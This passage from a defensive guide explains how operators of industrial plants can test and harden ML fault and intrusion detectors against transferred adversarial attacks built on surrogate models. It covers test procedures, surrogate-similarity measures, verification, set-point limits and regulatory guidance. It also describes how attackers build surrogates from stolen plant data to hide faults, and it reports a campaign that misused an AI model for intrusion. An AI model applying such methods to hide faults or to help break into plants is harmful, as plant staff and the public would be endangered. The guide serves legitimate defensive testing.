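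Storage is rarely an obstacle. At 8 bytes per value, 51 signals recorded every second need about 35 megabytes a day per copy, or about 26 gigabytes a year for both copies. The operator should send the log to a separate system that accepts new records but doesn't let anyone on the plant network change old ones. Access to that system should be restricted as tightly as access to the historian, because a complete log contains everything an attacker needs to train surrogates for the model and its monitors.

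## Testing a system before and after it goes into service

Logs help investigators after an attack, but operators can find weaknesses earlier by testing a frozen copy of their own system against attacks built on surrogate models. The test runs offline on archived readings, so a successful attack does no harm. The copy must include the preprocessing, the alarm threshold and any monitors, since each affects the result. An operator who buys a detector may have to get this copy from the supplier or ask the supplier to run the test.

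### A test procedure

Suppose a waterworks wants to test an anomaly detector that reads 50 signals in windows of four time steps. The operator first writes down what each attacker knows and can change. An eavesdropper might have recorded three days of SCADA traffic without knowing the type of model or the window length. They might be unable to see the detector's alarms but able to falsify five sensors at one pumping station by up to 2 percent of their range. An insider might have the whole archive. A result for the eavesdropper doesn't apply to the insider, so each needs a separate test.

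The operator then trains several surrogates on data that the attacker could get. The eavesdropper would have three days of readings from after the target's training period. If the target is a fault classifier, the eavesdropper has no labelled faults, so the surrogates have to learn from simulated ones. The surrogates should belong to different families, such as a linear model, a small neural network and a network with memory, and should read windows of different lengths.

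The operator adds the adversarial changes to the stream of readings before cutting it into windows, so that overlapping windows stay consistent. The changes must stay within each sensor's range and affect only signals the attacker can write. They should also preserve the physical relations between signals. If the attacker lowers a reported tank level, the reported flows should change to match, provided the attacker controls the flow meters. The operator should count examples that break such a relation separately, because they might go undetected in a plant without a physical check.

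The target then processes the unaltered readings, the adversarial ones, and readings with random noise of the same size. Suppose it detects 270 of 300 fault windows in the unaltered readings, 262 with noise and 216 with the transferred changes. If neither alteration led it to detect a fault it had previously missed, the attack hid 54 of the 270 detected faults, or 20 percent, and noise hid 8, or about 3 percent. Using the surrogate therefore raised the share of hidden faults by about 17 percentage points. The operator can count additional false alarms on normal windows in the same way. The success rate on the surrogate cannot replace this measurement. In the *FASER-IN* experiment, it was 13 percentage points higher than the rate against the actual detector.

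Results should list each fault type separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one type. Zhuo and colleagues studied one-variable attacks and examined how vulnerability varied across process variables and across fault classes. An operator could use a similar breakdown to see which faults an attacker could hide and which sensors the attacker would need to falsify.

The operator should repeat the test after every retraining and whenever a sensor, the preprocessing, the product or the alarm threshold changes. In the three-sensor example, the transferred change lowered the target's score by 0.10, which was not enough to hide an intrusion 0.12 above the threshold. If engineers raise the threshold by just 0.05 to reduce false alarms, the same change hides the intrusion.

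FEVA-ICS, the benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues, provides a framework for much of this testing. Its query attack was usually more effective than its surrogate attacks, so an operator whose detector accepts outside queries should test against both types of attack.

### Choosing surrogates

Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that testing a system against every possible surrogate is infeasible. An attacker can vary a surrogate's design, training data and settings in endless ways. Adversarial examples also tend to fill large connected regions of the input space, and a complete test would have to find every region that the target shares with any possible surrogate. Cox and Bunzel cite earlier work in which the shared regions extended in about 25 independent directions.

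Testing with two surrogates that have the same weaknesses largely repeats the same test. Cox and Bunzel therefore recommend using surrogates both similar and dissimilar to the target. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs.

To compute it, the tester runs *n* inputs through both networks and records the internal values in one layer of each. For each layer, the tester then builds an *n*-by-*n* table of how similar every pair of inputs looks to that layer. After centring the two tables, K and L, so that their rows and columns average zero, the tester calculates

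CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

This is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if both layers group the inputs the same way and close to 0 if their groupings are unrelated. The layers can have different sizes because the tables compare inputs, not individual units.

Cox and Bunzel recommend at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more. At least one should have a similarity to the target of about 0.55 or higher, and at least one of about 0.35 or lower. They say operators should adjust these thresholds to their field.

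The thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 image networks. The networks' similarity scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so both thresholds are two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about 2 percent of pairs would reach either one, and many targets would have no suitable surrogate among the 20 networks.

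The score is also poor at identifying closely related networks. The most similar pair, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, came from different families, even though the study included several versions of VGG and ResNet. This is probably because the score averages over all pairs of layers, including the first layer of one network and the last layer of the other, so even an identical copy would score below 1. Klause and Bunzel developed a second score that compares only layers at similar depths. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and was high for networks of the same family. Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about 0.70 and 0.45 for this score.

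Neither score works for decision trees, which have no layers. An operator with a tree-based detector could instead compare how often each surrogate's outputs agree with the target's.

### Can similarity predict the risk?

Cox and Bunzel say that regression can turn similarity into a risk estimate, but they do not specify an estimator or report an experiment of their own. The evidence again comes from Klause and Bunzel, who made adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the others. They then trained a decision tree on 80 percent of the data to predict the success rate from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. They tested it on the remaining 20 percent.

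A targeted attack is meant to cause one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer. The following table shows how often the prediction was within one percentage point of the measured rate.

| Attacks | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks | 96% | 74% |
| C&W | 91% | 71% |
| Attacks whose success varied little | 35% | 33% |
| White-box attacks | 3% | 4% |
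| All attacks | 8% | 4% |

For all attacks together, the tree predicted worse than always guessing the average would have, although the abstract emphasises the figures above 90 percent. The tree's good results may also have little to do with similarity, because the random split left the same networks in the training and test data. The tree could have identified a target by its number of layers and predicted the rate recorded for that target with other surrogates. Klause and Bunzel found no visible relation between similarity and success in the two well-predicted groups. A fairer test would have the tree predict rates for networks that were absent from its training data.

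The success rates are also puzzling. On average, attacks fooled the network they were made on in 87 percent of cases, yet most apparently fooled other networks in more than 90 percent. C&W and DeepFool seemed to transfer in 92 to 93 percent of cases and untargeted PGD in only 46 percent, although attacks that minimize the change to the input, as C&W and DeepFool do, usually transfer worse. The pattern would make sense if the transfer rates were the share of examples that the second network still classified correctly. The study concludes that simpler networks make better surrogates and that larger ones are easier targets, but both conclusions would then be reversed.

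All of these experiments used image networks, so no plant data supports the thresholds or the predictions. Varying the surrogates is still sensible, but the operator has the target and can measure their overlap directly by counting the examples that fool it.

Suppose a small trial tests three surrogates on the same 300 fault windows. Surrogate A hides 30 faults, B hides 28 and C hides 12. All of B's faults are among A's 30, but none of C's are, so A and C together hide 42 faults, while A and B hide only 30. The operator should keep A and C for the full test, even though B alone hides more faults than C. With more candidates, the operator can start with the surrogate that hides the most faults and repeatedly add the one that hides the most new ones.

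Testing should include a linear surrogate, a hardened one and a close copy of the target from the start, because of results in earlier experiments. It should also include an attack that combines several surrogates. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of five ways to improve transfer, though it requires more computation. The other four are training a network to generate changes, attacking several related versions of an input, modifying the gradients, and targeting features that different models share. A basic iterative gradient attack uses none of these methods, so a detector that withstands it may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for transfer.

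### The Transferability Feasibility Score

Many published attacks succeed because the surrogate closely resembles the target. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, proposed the Transferability Feasibility Score (TFS) to measure how much an attack on an intrusion detector depends on such a resemblance. The formula is

TFS = αF + βA + γD.

F measures how much the input variables, or features, of the two models overlap. It is the number of features both models use divided by the number that at least one of them uses. If the target uses 20 features, the surrogate uses 25 and they share 15, F is 15/30, or 0.5.

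A compares the models' designs. With each model's settings written as a list of numbers, Pₛ for the surrogate and Pₜ for the target,

A = 1 − ‖Pₛ − Pₜ‖ / ‖Pₜ‖.

D measures how similar their training data are. It equals 1/(1 + W), where W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the points of one dataset would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. D is 1 when the distributions are identical.

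The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. Ennaji and colleagues fit them by linear regression to the success rates observed in experiments.

Despite the name, a high score means that an attack is less feasible, because the attacker would need a surrogate unusually similar to the target. An operator still shouldn't take a high score as reassurance, because an intruder who has stolen the training data and the design documents could realistically build a surrogate that similar.

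Ennaji and colleagues tested the score on one pair of models with CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of ordinary computer-network traffic. The target was a random forest of 200 trees, and the surrogate was a neural network with three hidden layers. The attack moved the duration, packet count and byte counts of malicious connections in steps towards the averages of harmless traffic, and kept dependent values, such as bytes per second, consistent.

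The target's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.87, and it no longer detected any distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic from many sources. Those attacks apparently made up only about 11 percent of the test data, so missing all of them lowered overall accuracy only moderately. The TFS was 0.52, which Ennaji and colleagues describe as medium feasibility.

Ennaji and colleagues give the F component of this score as 1.0, although they list six features for the target and four for the surrogate. If the surrogate's four are all among the target's six, F should be 0.67. They report A as −0.61, although they define its range as 0 to 1. A forest's number of trees and a neural network's number of units have no common scale, so the distance between them has no clear meaning. They interpret the negative value as a serious obstacle to transfer, but in this experiment the attack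 hid every malicious connection.

One pair of models also isn't enough to determine the score's three weights. With the published components, including D = 0.61, weights of 0.39, 0.20 and 0.41 give a score of 0.52, and so do weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. Ennaji and colleagues claim that the score correlates highly with attack success, but one pair can't show this because a correlation needs results from several pairs. They did not test the score on plant data. Operators can use its three components as a checklist for describing an attacker, but the total isn't a reliable measure of risk.

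### How many trials are enough

A test in which every attack fails does not prove that the success rate is zero. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding and the trials are independent, the probability that all *n* fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with such a result at 95 percent confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For *n* = 300, this gives p = 0.99 percent. Because p is approximately 3/n, an operator who wants to rule out rates above 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 independent trials in which no attack succeeds. If 3 of 300 attacks succeed, the observed rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6 percent.

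Consecutive windows are not independent trials. If each window holds four readings and starts one reading after the previous window, 300 windows contain only 303 different readings, enough for 75 windows without overlap. At one reading every five seconds, the test covers about 25 minutes. Even windows without overlap may come from the same fault under the same operating conditions, so if an attack fails on one, it will probably fail on the next.

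The table shows how the conclusion changes with what the operator counts as a trial:

| Trials, all without a successful attack | Number | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent windows | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Independent windows | 300 | 1.0% |
| Windows without overlap, if they were independent | 75 | 3.9% |
| Independent windows of one fault type, with 300 spread over 20 types | 15 | 18% |
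| Separate occurrences of faults | 10 | 26% |

Collecting more windows from the same ten faults adds little. The operator needs more occurrences of faults, in different seasons or production modes. If real faults are too rare, a simulator can supply additional runs, although its results depend on how well it reproduces the plant. The simplest cautious method is to count each occurrence once and treat the attack as successful if it hides the fault for longer than the plant can tolerate.

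### An attacker with a better surrogate

The rates in the table apply only to the surrogates used in the test. Suppose an operator tests the three-sensor detector on 300 independent intrusions, each 0.12 above the threshold. Attacks computed on the original surrogate hide none of them, so the operator might conclude that the success rate is at most 1 percent. But attacks computed on a surrogate with the correct sign for the third sensor hide all 300.

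Testing with more surrogates helps, but their number is usually small. If five surrogates fail completely and an attacker's surrogate is a random draw from the same population, then by the calculation above, up to 45 percent of that population could still succeed. Attackers also don't choose surrogates at random. They can keep improving a surrogate, and an adaptive attacker will design it around the plant's defences.

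A white-box test gives a better idea of what an attacker could achieve with an improved surrogate, as the comparison between the power-grid classifiers and CITADEL showed. But even a white-box attack can miss the most harmful change, so a failed attack does not prove that the system is robust.

### Formal verification

A formal verification tool tries to prove that no adversarial example of a given size exists. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, define the problem with a margin. For a fault classifier, the margin is the score of the correct state y minus the highest score of any other state:

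μ(x) = min over k ≠ y of [f_y(x) − f_k(x)].

The classifier is provably robust at a window x₀ if μ(x) is positive for every x within ε of x₀. A better surrogate can't help an attacker in that case, because no change of size ε or less alters the classification.

For the three-sensor detector, the proof is that no change with ε = 0.1 can lower its score by more than 0.16, so it will still detect every intrusion whose original score is more than 0.16 above the threshold.

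Neural networks are much harder to verify. Many consist of units that output max(*t*, 0), where *t* is a weighted sum of their inputs. If the permitted changes can make *t* either positive or negative, the verifier has to consider both cases. Thirty such units have more than a billion combinations of cases. Verifiers save time by calculating a range for each unit, but this can lose information about how the units' values depend on each other.

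For example, suppose *s* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts max(*s*, 0) from max(*s* + 0.5, 0). The true difference is always between 0 and 0.5. A verifier that treats the two units separately calculates a range of 0 to 1 for the first and 0 to 1.5 for the second, so it allows for a difference as low as −1. It may then fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Troxell and colleagues built test networks around this problem and others like it. They note that attacks often expose a vulnerable network quickly, while it is harder to prove that a robust one has no adversarial examples.

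Researchers have applied verification to several industrial tasks. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes a fault detection system for satellites that combines neural networks with other methods. The researchers used the verifier Marabou on the small neural networks but could not verify the complete algorithm, because its designers had not built it to be verified. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) covers networks that classify a power system as safe or unsafe. The researchers used mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that can represent on-off choices, to find continuous ranges of inputs in which a network's classification can't change. They also retrained networks on the adversarial examples they found, which improved accuracy and robustness.

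For models that estimate a number, a proof has to establish a limit on how far the estimate can move. *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (2021) calculates such limits for estimates from noisy measurements and applies them to fault detection. The approach is promising for soft sensors because an operator could compare the limit with the error a process can tolerate.

Even a correct proof covers only the windows that the operator verified and changes up to ε, so an attacker who shifts a sensor by more than ε can still succeed. If the operator verifies 300 windows, the sample-size calculation still applies to windows outside the sample. A proof about the network alone also doesn't cover the preprocessing, and a filter that amplifies a small change in a reading could take the model's input outside the verified range. On the other hand, verification usually lets every input change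 independently, so it may find an adversarial example that no physical process could produce.

The verifier may contain errors. Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on networks built so that their robustness was known, and found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances. Such errors can go unnoticed when the correct answer is not known. The organisers of the annual competition for these tools settle some disagreements between verifiers by majority vote, and they count a network as robust at an input if no verifier finds a valid adversarial example.

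Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier programs for certifying the robustness of individual outputs could certify outputs that weren't robust, in ways an attacker could exploit. Some relied on approximations that don't guarantee a correct result. The researchers wrote a replacement and formally verified it. An operator who relies on a proof should therefore record the verifier's version and numerical settings, and check important results with a second tool.

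In *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, Ibn Khedher, Awadid and colleagues propose starting with formal verification and using adversarial attacks where verification isn't feasible. A plant operator could verify a small fault classifier on its own, then run transferred attacks against the complete system, including its preprocessing, threshold and monitors.

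## Putting the measures together in a working plant

No plant can apply every measure in full, so an operator has to decide how much effort to put into defending against transferred attacks compared with other risks, such as stolen passwords and failing pumps. An intruder who can already alter sensor data may have simpler ways to cause harm than building a surrogate model.

### Do real attackers bother with surrogates?

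Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems in practice, and that security staff therefore give adversarial examples low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. NIST, describing the same case, reports 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples, although Apruzzese and colleagues put the total at about 9,000 for July 2022. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best change. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector,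 the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

The same objection applies to plants. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, point out that someone who controls the channel carrying data to a model can insert any input that gives the desired answer, or change the answer itself. In a plant, the intruder can replay recordings of normal operation. Stuxnet's makers had ample resources and still used recorded readings to hide the attack from operators. Complete recordings also hid almost every intrusion from the four detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer tested.

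Research on network intrusion detectors has reached similar conclusions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) considers evasion attacks impractical, especially against detectors that keep changing as they learn. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that a real attacker can't read a deployed model's gradients and that outsiders can't normally query a network detector.

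Neither obstacle stops a transfer attack, which needs gradients and queries only on the surrogate. The attacker may not need gradients at all. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, and this method would also work on a surrogate.

Erba and colleagues found that replay can also backfire on an intruder who controls only some of the signals. An intruder who has taken over one pumping station therefore has more reason to calculate false readings than one who has taken over the central SCADA server.

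Calculated readings can also fail. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) describes how noise in sensors the attacker doesn't control can push the detector's score back over its threshold. The attacker has to aim for a lower score to leave room for this noise. If the threshold is 1.0 and the attacker aims for 0.8, noise can raise the score by up to 0.2 without causing an alarm, but reaching 0.8 may require controlling more sensors.

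### When a detector becomes a target

An intruder gains little by silencing a detector that nobody relies on, but much more if the operator has cut back manual inspections because the detector works well. Evidence about phishing is also a poor guide to attackers of this kind. A phishing gang can send thousands of messages even if most of them fail, whereas someone who wants to damage a particular reactor may get only one attempt and has reason to prepare it carefully.

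In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested attacks against detectors on a liquid-mixing test bed with a Siemens controller. They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to time small disturbances that wear out equipment and spoil the product while the process still looks normal. The attack reduced the detection rates of five neural-network detectors by 17 to 28 percent in the black-box setting, 29 to 69 percent in the grey-box setting and up to 99.95 percent in the white-box setting.

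This attack differs from one built on a surrogate, so the figures are not transfer rates, but they suggest that keeping a detector's design and data private can limit the damage. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors based on fixed physical relations, which might have flagged the disturbances.

Attackers tend to choose the easiest route that works, so the order in which an operator adds defences matters. Suppose an intruder needs two weeks to prepare a replay attack and ten weeks to prepare one with a surrogate model. Hardening the plant's model so that the surrogate attack takes 20 weeks would not delay the intruder, because the replay attack would still take two.

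Suppose the operator first protects a few sensors, so that recordings of the others no longer match the live readings. Replay then takes 15 weeks, because the attacker must also break into the protected sensors, and the surrogate attack becomes the fastest option at ten weeks. Hardening the model then raises the attacker's minimum time from ten weeks to 15.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend considering an attacker's effort in this way. They note that research papers usually count an attacker's queries but not the hours of human work. They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. This supports restricting access to plant data, even though a well-informed insider could get around the restriction.

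### Documented cases

NIST's section on real-world evasion covers face recognition, phishing and malware, and none of its examples comes from an industrial plant. Many of the face-recognition cases involved crude disguises. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including people wearing masks or showing pictures of someone else.

The closest example to a transfer attack involved Proofpoint, a commercial email filter. Researchers trained a substitute model and used what they learned from it to get messages past the real filter. NIST classes this as a demonstration that did not lead to attacks by criminals, but it shows that the method can work on a commercial product even when the attacker can't see its internal workings.

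*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It questions whether many would serve a real attacker's goals. In some, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. The transferred attacks on charging-station data, grid classifiers and the Tennessee Eastman process were also experiments.

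The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that none has happened. If a pump fails while every recorded reading looks normal, investigators will probably suspect the pump or a sensor. They could recognise an attack only if someone had kept the model's inputs and an independent record of the readings. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

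AI models may also reduce the skill an attack requires. Kim and colleagues describe an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025. Attackers used its model Claude against about 30 organisations to find vulnerabilities, steal passwords, move through networks and analyse stolen data. The attackers' own role was mainly to approve important decisions.

A model that can do this in an office network could help an intruder reach a historian, copy the archive and write the code for a surrogate. The campaign did not attack control systems, so it doesn't show how much AI would help with plant-specific steps, such as finding out which signal belongs to which valve. CISA expects AI-enabled attacks on both office and industrial systems to increase, but does not measure the skill they require. Operators shouldn't rely on surrogates remaining difficult to build.

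### Limiting the harm of a wrong output

The simplest limit is to let a model advise people without controlling equipment. CISA recommends restricting AI from active control unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. But an operator adds no protection by checking a diagnosis on a SCADA screen that shows the same falsified readings the model used. CISA suggests training staff to use other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage measurement or their own senses.

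An operator can also allow a model to add precautions but not remove them. A fault classifier could request an inspection or raise an extra alarm, but not cancel a conventional alarm or delay a shutdown. If a transferred attack then hides a fault from the classifier, the plant loses only the classifier's warning. The conventional alarms still work, provided nobody has relaxed them because of the classifier.

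Some models need to adjust the process directly. Suppose a soft sensor estimates the concentration of a product, and a controller uses the estimate to change a reactor's temperature set point. If *s* is the current set point and Δ the change that the controller requests, a limiter can calculate

s_new = min(s_max, max(s_min, s + min(r, max(−r, Δ)))).

Here r is the largest change allowed in one step, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest permitted set points. Without these two outer limits, an attacker could move the set point as far as they liked in many small steps.

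The size of r depends on how soon someone would notice an error. If a laboratory samples the product every four hours and needs an hour for the analysis, a false estimate could go unnoticed for five hours. If the process can tolerate a deviation of 2 °C, the set point may change by at most 2/5 = 0.4 °C an hour. The limit applies regardless of the soft sensor's output, so a justified correction of 2 °C also takes five hours. The limiter should run in the PLC, where an intruder on the model's computer can't switch it off.

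A set-point limit doesn't help if the attacker falsifies the thermometer reading before it reaches the PLC. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too low, the controller heats the reactor until the false reading matches the set point, and the true temperature ends up 2 °C too high. The plant therefore also needs a protection system that has its own sensors, controller and valves and shuts the process down when a reading reaches a fixed limit.

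In the reactor that Ghafouri and colleagues simulated, a protection system with a separate pressure gauge could have stopped the process before falsified data drove it past its safety limit. A mechanical relief valve needs no data, because the pressure itself opens it.

Operators have to keep these systems separate in practice. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, so an intruder can still target an independent controller that is reachable over a network. The controller also provides no independent check if it uses the thermometer whose readings the attacker has falsified. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in such environments, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

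### Running without the model

CISA asks operators to define in advance when a plant will stop using an AI system and return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators have to know how to bypass the model and what the plant can still do without it. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Operators could practise by running one shift a month without the model.

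The fallback must not be too easy to trigger. The monitor in the earlier example produces almost 15 false alarms a day. If each one caused a four-hour fallback, the total would be about 60 hours a day, and the plant would hardly ever use the model. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to keep the model out of use. A single flag should therefore lead to a check, and the plant should switch to the fallback only if the check finds a real discrepancy or if waiting would be dangerous.

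After an alarm about manipulated inputs, an operator could follow these steps:

1. Check the process with a local gauge, a manual measurement or another source outside the suspected data path. Start the normal emergency procedure if the process is unsafe.
2. Stop the model from changing set points. Return to a setting that the independent measurement supports, since the last automatic setting may already be wrong.
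3. Stop automatic retraining so that false readings can't influence the next model.
4. Preserve the logs and the current versions of the model and its preprocessing before anyone restarts a computer.
5. Compare the readings at each point in the data path. If a failed sensor explains the discrepancy, repair it and record the alarm as false.
6. If the evidence points to an intruder, cut off the affected part of the network in a way that keeps the process safe, then replace passwords, keys and altered software.
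7. Test the model with the stored inputs and put it back into advisory use first.

The third step guards against poisoning, which NIST describes as a danger for industrial detectors that engineers often retrain on recent data.

The operator should also tell the supplier about a confirmed attack, since other plants may use the same model. A supplier that learns of a weakness should notify the operator. CISA recommends requiring vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

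### What official texts ask for

In their voluntary December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need without AI. Operators who choose AI should test it outside production, protect the data, keep an inventory of AI components, log inputs and outputs, and plan for failures. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the industrial network without giving an AI service permanent access to the network.

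The guidance on contracts advises operators to ask where a model runs, whether it needs an internet connection, how the vendor uses plant data and whether the operator can disable the AI features. A contract that answers these questions also helps against transfer attacks, because it shows who else holds the model or the data needed to imitate it.

CISA mentions adversarial inputs once, as an example of an attack to include in threat models. It doesn't mention transferred attacks or recommend using different models to defend against them. It recommends alternative sensors and non-AI fallbacks, which can give an operator evidence from a source other than the attacked model. CISA notes that most international AI standards concern office systems and refers operators to three documents from the European standards body ETSI.

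NIST's 2025 taxonomy is a reference work and sets no requirements for plants. It explains transfer attacks and names three defences against evasion that have proved resilient: adversarial training, formal verification and randomized smoothing. In randomized smoothing, a classifier processes many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, provably no change to the input below a certain overall size can alter it.

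None of the three measures combines different models. NIST lists voting among several models, each of which can be trained on a different part of the data, as a defence against poisoning. It also advises testing any defence against an adaptive attacker, and cites a study in which adaptive attacks defeated 13 published defences.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, controls the connections between them and sets security levels by the expected attacker's skill and resources. It has separate parts for plant owners, service providers and product suppliers, which makes it useful for assigning tasks in a contract. The core requirements cover access, integrity, data flow and incident response in any control system. They support many of the measures against transferred attacks, but they don't mention such attacks or require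 the use of different machine-learning models.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model make a mistake (adversarial examples or model evasion). The article doesn't mention transferred attacks. Providers can use technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, to achieve robustness, but the article doesn't require the backup to use a different model.

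An industrial system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that falls under listed EU product-safety laws and requires assessment by an independent body. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A component used only for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component of such infrastructure, so an intrusion detector at a waterworks would normally fall outside this second category.

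The duties start on different dates for these two groups, and operators should take the dates from the current consolidated text, not older summaries. Most of the design duties fall on the provider, usually the supplier. An integrator who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, which could happen if they connect an advisory fault classifier to a shutdown function.

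Of these four texts, only NIST's taxonomy names transferred attacks, and none calls for an operator to run different models to defend against them. An operator who wants a transfer test or a second detector therefore has to specify it in the purchase contract.

### A guideline for choosing measures

The table below lists the measures in a reasonable order for a plant that has done little so far. "Strong" evidence means the protection follows from mathematics or established engineering, under the stated conditions. "Moderate" means experiments on industrial data support the measure, and "weak" means the evidence comes mainly from tests on images or from very few industrial tests.

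| Measure | Attacker requirement removed | Strength of evidence | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory use and set-point limits | A wrong output that changes the process quickly | Strong, if the limits run outside the model | Low to moderate; slower corrections | People trust the false advice, or the sensor deceives the controller |
| Independent protection system | Control over every barrier to an accident | Strong, if it shares no sensors or network with the model | High if the plant lacks one | An intruder reaches both systems |
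| Restricted data and model files | Data or weights for a good surrogate | Weak; data from other machines may be enough | Low to moderate | Earlier leaks, public models, simulators |
| Hidden scores and query limits | Outputs from which to learn or refine an attack | Moderate; query attacks do severe damage in industrial tests | Low | Surrogates trained on leaked data need no outputs |
| Network zones and authenticated readings | A way to alter the input | Strong between the devices that create and check the tag | Moderate to high with old equipment | A compromised endpoint or a manipulated sensor |
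| Physical checks with protected sensors | Freedom to invent consistent readings | Moderate | Moderate; needs calibration | Slow drift within the measurement error |
| Tests with several surrogates | None directly; the test finds remaining weaknesses | Moderate | Moderate; repeated after each change | The attacker has a better surrogate |
| A second detector with different inputs | One change that fools every detector | Weak | High; more training and more false alarms | Shared weaknesses |
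| Adversarial training | A small change that is enough to fool the model | Moderate for the changes used in training | Lower accuracy and longer training | Changes of another size or form |
| Monitor for manipulated inputs | The ability to attack unnoticed | Moderate for known attacks, weak for adaptive ones | Low computing cost, much staff time | Too many false alarms |

The first two measures have priority because they limit the damage even if the attacker has a perfect surrogate. Testing comes before a second detector and adversarial training because its results help the operator choose between them. A plant with no one available to investigate a monitor's alarms should postpone the monitor, even a good one, and spend the money on a protected sensor.

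The order of these measures can depend on where the model runs. If a supplier runs it as an online service, query limits become urgent. If it runs inside a PLC and controls equipment within milliseconds, a person can't approve each action, so the plant has to rely on automatic limits.

### Example: a fault classifier in a chemical plant

In an example plant with a heated reactor, a classifier reads 50 signals from the historian, recognises 20 faults and shows its diagnosis in the control room. A supplier trained the classifier, and an integrator connected it to the plant. The operator wants to know whether an intruder who controls one PLC could hide a dangerous fault.

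The operator starts with the faults instead of the model. The reactor normally runs at 120 °C. If its cooling valve sticks, the temperature rises by 0.5 °C a minute. The classifier usually recognises the fault after three minutes. A conventional alarm sounds at 126 °C, and the protection system stops the feed at 130 °C.

If a transferred attack hides the fault from the classifier but leaves the other systems working, the conventional alarm sounds after

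(126 − 120) / 0.5 = 12 minutes.

The attack gives the operator nine minutes less warning. If nobody responds, the protection system triggers an unplanned shutdown after 20 minutes. But if all three systems use the same thermometer, an attacker who falsifies its reading can stop them all from reacting. The operator therefore installs a separate thermometer for the protection system before spending anything on the classifier.

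A leaking pump seal releases a flammable liquid, but the pressure falls too little to trigger the conventional alarm. The classifier detects the leak from small changes in pressure, flow and motor current, so a successful attack could leave it unnoticed until an employee walks past.

The supplier then tests a frozen copy of the complete system, assuming that the intruder has three months of plant data and can falsify the eight signals of one PLC. Suppose the classifier recognises 40 simulated occurrences of each fault when there is no attack, and the transferred examples then hide two of the cooling faults (5 percent) and 18 of the seal leaks (45 percent).

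Suppose adversarial training reduces the number of leaks hidden by the attack from 18 to six, but makes the classifier miss five of the 40 even without an attack. The operator could instead install a gas detector next to the pump, with its own connection to the control room. The detector doesn't depend on the falsified signals, and it can also catch leaks that the classifier misses by accident. If it responds reliably to this liquid, it is probably the better choice, and the operator can leave the classifier unchanged.

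If no separate sensor could detect the leak, adversarial training or a second model with different inputs would be worth adding. The operator would then have to repeat the test with surrogates matched to the new defence.

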